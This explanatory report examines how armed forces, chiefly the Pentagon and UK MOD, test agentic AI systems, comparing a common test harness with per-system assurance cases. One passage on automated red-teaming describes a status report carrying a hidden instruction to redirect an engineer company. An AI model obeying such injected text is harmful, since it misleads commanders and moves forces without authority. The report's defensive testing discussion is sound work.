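# Testing agentic AI systems for defence: why a standard regime is hard to build

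## What an agentic system is and how armed forces test what they buy

An agentic AI system is software that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agentic system assigned to keep a fuel plan current can query a database, find that one depot has stopped reporting, look for the missing figure in another feed, rewrite the plan and send it out. Armed forces are buying such systems for office work, for the defence of their own computer networks, and for command and control (how a commander directs forces towards a mission).

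Armed forces test and evaluate what they buy. In military usage, testing means collecting evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War) has promised to test rigorously its agentic systems for commanders, but there is no agreed standard for what that testing has to show. Some people who work on the problem want one shared set of tests for every system, while others want a separate test plan for each. Others want to field systems early and do most of the learning in use, or to delay until better methods exist.

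### Model, agent, deployed system

The core of an agentic system is a *model*, a trained AI that takes in text or images and produces text. The model cannot look anything up or send anything by itself, so engineers wrap it in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal and the record so far, and the model returns a next step, such as a request for a unit's fuel state. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the answer to the record and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or time. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and resulting changes in one run is a *trajectory*. Two trajectories can end in the same answer and still differ in important ways, for example if the system opened a database in one of them that it should not have opened.

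Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a generic architecture for agentic systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, and warn that real ones may differ. The tools are the sensors, databases, outside services and connected command systems that the scaffold may call. The memory holds the working notes of one session and can also carry material from one session, and one watch officer, to the next. The system may hand parts of a job to *delegated agents*, further instances that each take a sub-task, such as supply, strike options or intelligence collection, and send back a result, often in plain prose. The operator sets the goal, reads the recommendations and can overrule them.

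These parts make up three levels. The *model* is the trained AI alone. The *agent* is the model plus its scaffold. The *deployed system* is one or more agents together with their operators and the organisation around them. Testers distinguish the levels because each can fail in its own way. A model can misread a report. An agent whose model reads the report correctly can still query the wrong source, or carry a mistake from an early step into later ones. An agent that works properly can still do harm in a headquarters where two officers each assume that the other is checking it. Richard and colleagues point out that introducing an agent changes who decides what and who knows what among the staff, and that this affects how well people and software perform together even if the technology stays the same.

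What a tester has on the bench is always one *configuration*: an exact model version with particular prompts, tools, permissions, memory and supervision setting.

### The reassignment assistant

In an invented case, close to a force-allocation scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, a divisional headquarters has an assistant that reads its units' status reports, queries logistics feeds for fuel, transport and spare parts, and proposes reassignments. Without being asked, the assistant proposes moving an engineer company from a finished river crossing to a damaged airfield forty kilometres away, because the company is idle, has the right equipment and has enough fuel for the road. The assistant runs continuously and starts to include new units in its proposals when they come under the division's command.

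The assistant comes in three versions.

| Version | What the software does | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises only | Shows the proposal and the reasons for it | Writes and sends any order | No unit moves |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the order and sends it once the officer approves | Approves, edits or rejects | No unit moves |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the order when a set time runs out, say ten minutes | Can stop the order within that time | The unit moves |

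All three versions can run on the same model, with the same feeds and nearly the same screen. They differ in a permission and a timer, and scales of autonomy try to capture this kind of difference. Suppose the company's fuel figure is two days old and wrong. An officer who has to write the order has a chance to notice the date on the figure. In the approval version, the officer only has to click, so there is less chance to notice it. In the third version, a busy officer may not see the proposal before the trucks leave.

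### From requirement to decision

Military testing usually runs in a fixed order, though programmes overlap the stages and repeat them, software programmes especially.

It starts with a *requirement*, in which the people who need the system write down what it must do, how well and under what conditions. In the United States, these people are typically the headquarters staff of one of the services, or a combatant command, which is a headquarters responsible for operations in one region or of one kind. The requirement for the reassignment assistant might be to produce feasible proposals for up to forty units within five minutes, with a third of the logistics feeds down. The declared roles, conditions and limits form the system's *operating envelope*, and nobody has claimed that the system works outside it.

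*Developmental test* takes place during design, to find faults and check the product against its specification. The programme office, the government team that manages the purchase, is responsible for it. The contractor's engineers do much of the work, and government laboratories and test ranges do the rest. Testers would give the assistant made-up status reports, cut off feeds, plant contradictory fuel figures and see what it proposes. A language model can return different answers to the same input, so they would also have to run the same configuration on the same problem many times and record how much the results differ, which is called *run-to-run variance*. For the repetitive work they would use a *test harness*, the infrastructure that runs a system through its tests, records each trajectory and scores it.

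*Operational test* checks whether the system works for its mission. US law describes it as a field test under realistic combat conditions by typical military users. Each service has an agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, to run these tests independently of the people who built or bought the system. For the largest programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also approves the test plan and reports to Congress. A real divisional staff would use the assistant through an exercise of several days, short of sleep, with radios failing and an opposing force sending false reports.

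Richard and colleagues separate the *decision to field* a system from the testers' work. Testing generates data, and evaluation is the judgement of that data. A decision-maker, typically from outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may reasonably accept a system with known faults because the alternative is worse.

Software that connects to a military network also needs an *authorisation to operate*, in which a designated official accepts the security risk. The authorisation concerns the protection of data and networks, not how well the software does its job.

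This sequence settles who tests and when, but each programme still chooses what counts as passing. A standard regime would add common tasks, so that every reassignment assistant faces the same planning problems, and common measures, such as the share of proposals that experienced planners judge feasible. It would set thresholds that a system must meet before it goes to a unit. It would also require all reports to use the same format and include the configuration, the number of runs and the failures. Without these requirements, two sellers can truthfully say that their assistants passed an operational test, even if one handled six units in clear weather and the other handled sixty under jamming. Richard and colleagues, citing the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, call present practice in testing frontier AI largely ad hoc. They prefer an *assurance case*, which consists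 of a claim about a system, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim.

### Three American cases

The agents that the US military is using or building differ widely. The most numerous are the office agents on GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. In March 2026 the portal added Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds a working agent from a user's description of a task in ordinary language. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which are assessments of what an operation will require, and the user should review each draft before submitting it. The Department of War's announcement,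 *Launch of Agent Designer*, also mentions memos made from images and apps for financial data. Users can share an agent with colleagues, who can use it immediately.

Richard and colleagues see agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic the more it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a human in between, and adapts to circumstances nobody foresaw. A tool that drafts a report for its user to correct does little to act on its surroundings directly.

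The only approval that officials describe for these agents is the platform's authorisation to operate at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. An unnamed Pentagon official cited it to Breaking Defense as reassurance about the agents. It is fair evidence of data security, but it does not show whether a user-built agent gets the fuel right in a staff estimate. Robert Malpass, a deputy to the Pentagon's AI chief, praised a test team that was working on how to evaluate workflows that include AI, which suggests that the method was still being developed when users had already built 100,000 agents.

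It is unclear how many agents there are now. Breaking Defense's official counted more than 103,000 by mid-April and 1.1 million sessions, each being one use by one person, or about eleven sessions per agent on average. In May the Department of War claimed hundreds of thousands of agents in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In early July Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, again reported more than 100,000, citing a speech by Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Google puts the number above half a million in *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page it sponsored on Defense One. Some of the gap may arise because some figures include every agent built and others only those still in use, but none of the sources gives its counting method. The user figures also differ. In one week of September, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power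 users’*, gave a total of 1.7 million users, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported an official's higher count. A defence intelligence security official conceded in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

Military users also build agents for work other than paperwork. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, described an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His team developed it in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The team builds on GenAI.mil and two other platforms. The published figure measures hours saved, and a tester would also want to know how many errors the agent made.

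Agent Network is much closer to combat. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026 as one of seven flagship projects in its AI strategy. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own, and a commander makes every decision. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The main contractors are Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents, and Palantir, which built the Pentagon's chief AI command platform, the Maven Smart System.

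Commanders approve the actions, but it is harder to establish who approves the system for use. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found only two officials listed on the office's website, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven programme. When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gave no plan, measures or results.

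Even the scope of Agent Network is uncertain. According to the summary of the January strategy in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), it extends from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The June announcement, however, is about presenting options. Both descriptions could be right if the agents assist at every step and a person makes every decision, but a tester would need to know which steps involve the agents.

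Army Cyber Command's agents work on a live network. Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, began building them in April 2026. Each agent is built to do the job of a human in the cyber force, such as a data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, 17 agent elements were scanning the Pentagon's network every day. The Army had taken about 45 days to train agents to copy human workflows, and had chosen not to use commercial frontier models. In October, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents.

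The approval process imitates the one for soldiers. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that an agent needs "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before it gets a mission and that no agent may accept operational risk on its own, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. The agents operate first in a sandbox, a sealed-off practice environment, and later on the Army's real network, while people check and retrain them. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the usual sequence. The sandbox partly serves as developmental test and the supervised missions partly as operational test, though Eubank did not say that different people train and approve the agents. He said that none of the agents had yet strayed, but gave no error rates or pass marks.

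In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank also said that all the agents' work has a human in the loop, and described machine teams that check in with a human team daily. If the agents act on the network between check-ins, this is much looser oversight than approval before each action. He expects to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents improve. The same command is also developing an offensive tool that, as Help Net Security reports, must operate "with minimal human oversight".

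### One name, several systems

A product name is a poor guide to how widely an agent is used, which model it runs on or how much it does without a human. A GenAI.mil agent can be a niche tool that one person used once, or one that thousands of people open every week. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the portal has offered three companies' models since the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini, and that the ChatGPT version has its own way to make custom assistants. An Army network-analyst agent may submit every task to a human this month and do some of them alone next year, with the same job title.

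A seller could likewise offer all three versions of the reassignment assistant under one name, with the supervision setting in a menu. To clear the version that only advises, testers need to know whether its proposals are sound and whether a staff plans better with it than without it. For the version that acts after approval, they also need to know how often officers approve a bad order. For the version that acts unless stopped, they need to know whether an officer can catch a bad order within ten minutes when the link to headquarters keeps dropping, and whether anyone can recall a company that is already on the road. Passing the advising version would not answer the questions about the other two, but its certificate would carry the same product name.

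## The case for one test harness and government benchmarks

Suppose two companies bid to supply the reassignment assistant. One reports that planners judged 94 per cent of its assistant's proposals feasible, and the other reports 81 per cent. Each company chose its own scenarios, judges and number of runs, so a buyer cannot use these figures to rank the bids, even if both companies reported them honestly.

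Supporters of common testing want the government to test both assistants in the same scenarios, on machines it controls, and score them by the same rules. Apart from run-to-run variance, any difference in the results then comes from the products, and the buyer can compare them without relying on the sellers' figures.

Supporters also expect a shared harness to reduce duplicated work. The same software can cut a network link or record an agent's trajectory whether the system being tested is a fuel planner or a reassignment assistant. If ten programmes each want to try six models and build every connection separately, they need sixty integrations. With a standard interface they need sixteen, because each model and each programme's test set connects once. The saving grows whenever a company releases another model. A programme that builds its test from scratch may finish after the seller has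 replaced the model.

Some of the demand comes from the programmes themselves. The Pentagon's AI office, then still the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), surveyed them. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, programmes were paying for their own test resources and still wanted department-wide support. The office also thought the Pentagon's AI testers lacked experience and knowledge of the field. It hoped that shared guides and tools would take a tester with no AI training 80 to 90 per cent of the way to a good test.

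### MYSTIC DEPOT

The most ambitious attempt at common testing is MYSTIC DEPOT, a solicitation of 11 March 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked industry for a test harness and for methods of building government benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* quotes the aim as "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic assessment of any AI system". The two organisations intend to use the harness in many programmes, on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection.

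The harness begins with a *model interface*, which connects it to the system being tested. The defence journalist Michael Peck reported that the Defense Innovation Unit wants a pluggable design that gives no company or architecture a built-in advantage. The interface only has to pass text in and out for a chatbot, but for the reassignment assistant it would also have to supply simulated status reports, logistics feeds and a channel for sending orders, because the assistant uses these as tools.

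The *execution engine* runs the tasks. It might load a situation with forty units and their fuel states, start the assistant, and stop it when it returns a proposal or runs out of time. It would restore the original situation before the next run. This reset matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an order sent or a note left in memory during one run could change the next.

A *measurement and scoring system* turns each run into results, such as the time taken, whether the trucks had enough fuel for the road, and whether the assistant opened a database without permission. The *output and reporting layer* presents these results so that decision-makers can understand and act on them, for example on a single page that shows the two bids side by side.

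The agencies want *continuous monitoring and analytics* to automate the intake and evaluation of models. If a seller changed the model inside its assistant, the harness could rerun every scenario within days, and the buyer would see which scores had risen or fallen.

The agencies also want to simulate stress and failing networks in a controlled, reproducible way. Radio jamming in a field exercise is hardly ever the same twice, but in the harness both assistants could lose the same fuel feed in the fourth minute and get it back in the ninth. *Automated red-teaming* would attack the system to find its weaknesses, for example with a status report that contains a hidden instruction to send the engineer company elsewhere. Stored attacks are easy to repeat on every new model, though they cover only methods that somebody has already thought of.

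The last part compares people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. Experts would assess workload, usability and how well each arrangement performs the mission. According to Peck, the evaluation must show whether the joint team does better than either alone. For example, one group of planners might solve twenty reassignment problems by hand, the assistant would solve them by itself, and another group would solve them with its help. Even if the assistant scored excellently by itself, it would fail this comparison if planners did worse with it than without it.

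This comparison makes the promised speed harder to achieve. The rest of the harness can run overnight, but the comparison needs staff officers who have not already seen the twenty problems. If sellers update their models every few months, the team results will probably lag behind the automatic ones.

Companies had thirteen days to respond, until 24 March. The Defense Innovation Unit describes notices of this kind as broad problem statements, which leave room for solutions it had not thought of. Neither agency appears to have announced an award or published a result by early December 2026, so it is still unknown whether any company can supply what they described.

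### How the agencies want benchmarks built

The harness is only as useful as the tasks it runs, and the agencies asked for a full method for making them. The first step is to find out what users need. For the reassignment assistant, benchmark builders would ask divisional planners what it should do for them and which mistakes would do the most harm. They would then split the mission into tasks small enough to measure, such as noticing that a unit is idle, matching its equipment to a job, estimating fuel for the road and spotting an out-of-date report.

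Next, the builders design the input scenarios, with their maps, reports and planted errors, and write the scoring criteria. For example, a proposal might fail outright if the unit could not reach its destination, and otherwise lose points for every hour of avoidable delay.

A score of 70 is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary system would get. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the agencies want to set baselines with open models, which anyone can download and run. The government can keep such a model unchanged for years and run it again on every new version of the benchmark. If an old open model also scores 70 on reassignment, the bidder's product offers no measurable improvement on that task.

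Validation checks whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure, gives similar results when repeated, and separates strong systems from middling ones. Published benchmarks often fall short of this. If every bidder scores 98, the buyer knows that they can all do the tasks but still cannot choose between them. Maintenance means revising the tasks as missions and models change. After each revision, new scores cannot be compared with earlier ones unless testers rerun the older systems, so the agencies will also have to keep those systems working.

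The benchmark must also resist gaming, such as a seller tuning its product to the test questions. Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, expected developers to train language models on practically all public data, including test questions. They recommended a private test set for each task, which the Pentagon would use only for testing. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, will similarly grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. But a seller who cannot see a question cannot point out that the official answer is wrong.

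### Earlier tools and a proposed hub

The Pentagon has built shared test tools before, and they worked best on simpler kinds of AI. By early 2024 the CDAO was offering JATIC, a collection of software libraries for testing AI models. They could attack a model with doctored inputs, add realistic distortions to images and produce standard reports as PowerPoint slides. The office limited JATIC to testing models and began with programs that classify images or find objects in them. It reasoned that such tools would serve many missions, whereas the later stages of testing need knowledge of a particular field. An image classifier also suits a shared harness because it takes one picture and returns one label, which the tester can check against a label already supplied by a person.

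The CDAO's experience helping programmes with their tests also gives reasons for caution. CDAO staff warned testers that their starting metrics would not be the right ones and would need continual revision. The staff also found that generative AI had made it more important to evaluate the person and the software as a unit, which JATIC did not attempt.

Freeman and colleagues at Virginia Tech found the same limit. Working for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, they designed a general harness, built a simple prototype and applied the design to two kinds of AI. They called the work "decently straightforward" software engineering for programs that classify radio signals, with open-source tools widely available. They concluded that testers of language models needed more research on metrics, data sets and how to weigh results when a system's objectives compete. A harness for a whole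 system would also have to account for its users and the other systems around it. They had not distinguished between language models and systems built on them, and recommended that later work do so.

The scoring rules should specify how many minutes of delay a planner should accept for a safer route. Models have improved greatly since September 2024, but that does not settle this trade-off, and Freeman and colleagues found the method for setting it undeveloped.

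*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, sets out a more detailed plan for common testing. It starts from a pilot that the Pentagon launched in February 2024 with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI and evaluates models. The memo proposes that the Pentagon take over the lead on benchmarking from companies and create a hub, run by its AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit in consultation with the AI chiefs of other government agencies. The hub would keep a central repository of tasks, metrics, results and lessons for later programmes to reuse.

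The proposal is most persuasive on timing. The fellow would make sellers take part in benchmarking before the Pentagon awards a contract, when a poor result can still change who wins. After the award, the same result may lead to an expensive renegotiation. The budget is less convincing. The fellow would add $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research, but the proposal's example of an advanced model that is costly to benchmark is GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

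The proposal combines a standard framework for the whole department with benchmarks for particular regions and missions. This is sensible, since a model that does well in Europe may do badly in a contested Pacific. Two programmes with different regional benchmarks could not compare their scores, but they would still share a repository, a method and a report format.

### What Congress has required

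Congress has already ordered a common framework, though not a common pass mark. The order is in section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy, for fiscal 2026. It became law on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Date | What the Pentagon must have done |
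|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Formed a cross-functional team, under its AI chief, to write the framework |
| 1 January 2027 | Named functional leads, the organisations responsible for AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the assessment framework and the rules for governing it |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed every major AI system with the framework |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and security rules. It must also let the Pentagon use assessments by other agencies, so a civilian evaluation could make some military testing unnecessary. After each deadline the Pentagon has thirty days to brief the defence committees in Congress. It does not have to tell the public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon formed the team on time.

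Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. They find this partly understandable, because a threshold written into law soon goes out of date and is hard to change. They worry more about the pace of development, since companies release new frontier models many times a year. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement so that it can adopt the most advanced models quickly. That revision was due about eight months before the framework for assessing the models.

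The duty to assess also has gaps. A "major" system must have at least 500 Pentagon users a year and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The reassignment assistant could go unassessed if only one division used it, because that division's planning staff might number a few dozen. User counts are an especially poor measure for agents, since an agent that takes over more of a job may leave fewer people using it. The section also provides for a framework for AI *models* but requires the Pentagon to use it to assess major *systems*, so the team must decide how much of the scaffold and the staff to include.

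The same act also requires the intelligence agencies to track how effective and safe their AI systems are and to set risk-based testing standards for common uses, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. A harness built for both MYSTIC DEPOT sponsors could in principle help meet these requirements and the Pentagon's.

The act for fiscal 2027 would add more, but it was not yet law at the start of December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version would create a framework to speed up the approval, deployment and governance of models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. The bill the full House passed on 22 July would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

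The Senate committee's draft goes further on testing, with test criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI and a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not have enough testers to do this.

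Senators blocked debate on the bill in July, and Congress still had to negotiate a joint text when it returned after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members were still pushing for additions.

### What a harness leaves open

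A common harness can standardise execution, logging and reporting. Both bidders' assistants would start from the same situation, have the same time and lose the same feeds. The harness would record every trajectory in the same format, and every report would state the configuration, because a model's score can change with its scaffold. This alone would remove much of what made the 94 and 81 per cent figures impossible to compare.

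Someone still has to choose the tasks. Of the two assistants, the one that is better at planning to move forty units along good roads might be worse at planning to move them between islands. Someone also has to define success, because the scoring software will consistently apply whatever rule it is given. One planner may approve of sending the idle engineer company to the airfield, while another rejects it because the company is the only reserve if the enemy attacks the river crossing.

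The threshold is a separate choice, and a responsible official has to make it for each use. The harness can report that 90 per cent of a system's proposals are feasible. That might be good enough for an assistant that only advises, and far too low for one that sends orders unless an officer stops it.

Supporters can reasonably reply that every test forces somebody to make these choices, and that at present a seller or a single programme office may make them without telling anyone else. With a shared harness, they would be written down, and a rival company or the next programme could challenge them. Section 1533's functional leads could make the choices, since the Secretary of Defense must select these leads partly for their ability to set assessment standards. The law makes the Pentagon's AI chief the lead for business systems and leaves the Secretary to choose the lead for command and control.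 Until that lead is in place and has set tasks and thresholds, each headquarters that buys a reassignment assistant could load its own into the common harness.

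## The case for a separate test plan and assurance argument for each system

Supporters of separate test plans favour letting each headquarters choose its own tasks and thresholds. They argue that a test result holds only for the system tested and the conditions of the test, and that two headquarters rarely field the same agentic system in the same conditions. Armed forces can still standardise the method of reasoning: how a programme states its claims, what evidence it collects, and how it reasons from that evidence to the claims.

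Richard and colleagues explain why a test result does not automatically apply to a system in service. Testers collect evidence from a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures. The evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches its actual use. Suppose a reassignment assistant scored 90 per cent on a common benchmark. It may have started with an empty memory, while the one at headquarters has six weeks of notes. The benchmark may have cut one logistics feed at a time, although real jamming cuts several together. Its problems may have involved twenty units on good roads, but the division has forty units and two rivers to cross. Its scorers may have counted whether units arrived on time and ignored what they left undefended, which the commander also cares about. The score could be accurate,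 but someone would still have to explain why it is relevant to this division, and another division would need a different explanation.

A separate plan also lets testers focus on the mistakes that would do the most harm. A division with long supply lines would test the fuel estimates hardest, while one defending a river would check whether the assistant ever sends away the only reserve.

A programme with its own test plan could still run it on a shared harness. The disagreement is about how much a pass on common tasks shows about a particular system. Most separate testing is needless repetition if an agent's results barely change with its tools, memory or mission, but if small changes to these alter its behaviour a lot, a commander can learn little about their own system from a common pass.

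### How an assurance case works

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the steps of an assurance case. A team starts with a broad claim, such as that the system is safe to use, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for concrete evidence to support. It then writes the arguments that link evidence to claims, and gathers the evidence from tests, simulations, design documents and mathematical analysis. The team also looks for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence, and either answers them or records them. It repeats these steps while the system is still being built, so that engineers can change the design in response to any weakness it finds.

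For the reassignment assistant, the broad claim might be that it is fit to propose moves for this division. No single test could show that, so the team would split it into narrower claims on subjects such as fuel, equipment, reserves and false reports. If most of the bad fuel estimates in early trials relied on old figures, the team could limit its fuel claim to estimates based on figures less than a day old. This part of the case might look as follows, with invented numbers.

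| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the version that acts after approval, at least 98 per cent of proposed moves leave the unit enough fuel to arrive. This holds for up to forty units, with up to a third of the logistics feeds down and no fuel figure more than a day old. |
| Evidence from the bench | The assistant solved 500 simulated problems ten times each. In 4,970 of the 5,000 runs, the unit had enough fuel. |
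| Evidence from an exercise | Over five days, a divisional staff checked 120 proposals against the fuel actually in the vehicles. In 119 cases there was enough. |
| Argument | Both tests used the configuration that the division will field. The team took the simulated problems from the division's own past reports, and feeds failed in the exercise much as they had on the bench. The bench result should therefore hold in service, within the stated limits. |
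| Doubt | The assistant never had more than five days of notes in its memory. In service it will have months of them. |

The argument needs both pieces of evidence. The bench test is large, although its effective sample is 500 problems because the ten runs of each problem share the same roads and units, and it is only a simulation. The exercise is realistic but too small to support the claim alone, since one failure in 120 is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent, twice what the claim allows. The exercise mainly serves to show that the simulation resembles real life. If the staff had seen feeds fail in ways that the bench never reproduced, the argument would no longer hold, even though both success rates would still look excellent.

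The doubt about memory is a defeater that the team has not yet answered. An old note about how much fuel a company burns might mislead the assistant long after the company has changed its vehicles. The team could repeat the bench test with months of artificial notes, or clear the memory every five days and limit the claim accordingly. If it does neither, an official has to decide whether to accept the doubt, which the written case at least makes visible.

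### What American guidance requires

American guidance already favours tailored testing, but it omits much of what makes agentic systems hard to test. The most binding document, Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Every test strategy must include model metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's positive identifications that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). The strategy must also explain how the programme will derive further metrics and tailor them to the system and its mission.

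The standard metrics suit a program that looks for tanks in photographs, because each photograph contains a definite number of tanks. They are hard to apply to the reassignment assistant, because nobody has a complete list of the good moves it should find.

In the same manual, the Pentagon requires testing the model together with its users and the rest of the system, but makes testing the model by itself optional. Testers must hold back data from the developers. They must also define the conditions in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for its performance across all those conditions. This comes close to requiring an assurance argument, though the manual does not use that term.

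For systems that keep learning, the test plan must state when and how often the model trains, including during the test. Testers must describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges as the system changes. For autonomous systems, testers also assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does and notice unexpected behaviour in time to react.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. These duties do not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. DoD promises to add the other kinds when test procedures for them mature. Test plans must still allow for hallucinations, even though these are typical of the generative systems that the manual excludes. The manual may no longer be in force in this form.

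The two 2025 guidebooks are advisory. The February one, DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), supports a central premise of the case for separate plans. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in the input can alter them. Developers also tend to change configurations quickly. These problems make it harder to generalise from particular tests to the judgements a programme needs. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, help to write testable requirements, and use mathematical proofs alongside physical trials.

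The February guidebook covers machine learning in some detail but leaves the emerging problems of generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still listed the February guidebook among the available guidance on its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page in February 2026.

The September guidebook, which contains the steps of an assurance case, covers autonomous systems that act physically on land or in the water, air or space. DoD describes it as "not a directive" and plans to update it relatively often. The guidebook argues that when no operator has continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. For systems that learn in service, it recommends continuous testing to catch any loss of existing abilities.

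The same guidebook summarises Directive 3000.09, a binding rule that applies only to weapons. Under it, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require tailored tests of each new or revised operating state of an autonomous weapon. The guidebook advises following the directive's principles for other autonomous systems too.

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) also published four frameworks in May 2024 as a first step towards more detailed guidance (CDAO, 2024). They help testers decide what to consider when evaluating the model, its integration with other systems, the people who use it, and its performance in operations. For operational performance, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) calls for representative missions against realistic adversaries.

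The model framework includes monitoring for drift, a gradual change in performance after the system enters service. The announcement does not treat autonomy as a separate subject. CDAO still listed the frameworks among its resources in July 2026.

None of these documents fully covers a reassignment assistant built on a language model. The manual excludes generative AI, and the February guidebook postpones most of it. The September guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. That probably rules out even the version that sends orders unless an officer stops it, because the trucks carry out the physical action. The Pentagon's general instruction on testing still requires developmental and operational tests, and the four frameworks would help a team plan them, but the team would have to work out for itself how much evidence about the AI is enough. Separate test plans for systems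 like this one result more from missing rules than from deliberate policy.

### British policy and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) explicitly covers such an assistant. It applies to software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics, and to some uses of large language models, though not to common office tools when the risk is low. In the policy, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended practice.

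Programmes must test the AI across its declared operating conditions, including realistic cases at the edges, and must show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside them. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, in case the AI has lost an ability. They must also monitor its performance in use. The policy recommends but does not require one part of an assurance case, which is evidence for the programme's argument that its testing was sufficient. A programme that cannot meet a requirement may tailor the policy if it assesses and manages the added risk. The ministry sets no separate test for each level of autonomy, but programmes must consider that more autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions.

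The ministry declines to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so the same concept can succeed or fail depending on choices made at any point in its life. The ministry thus officially endorses judging each system separately.
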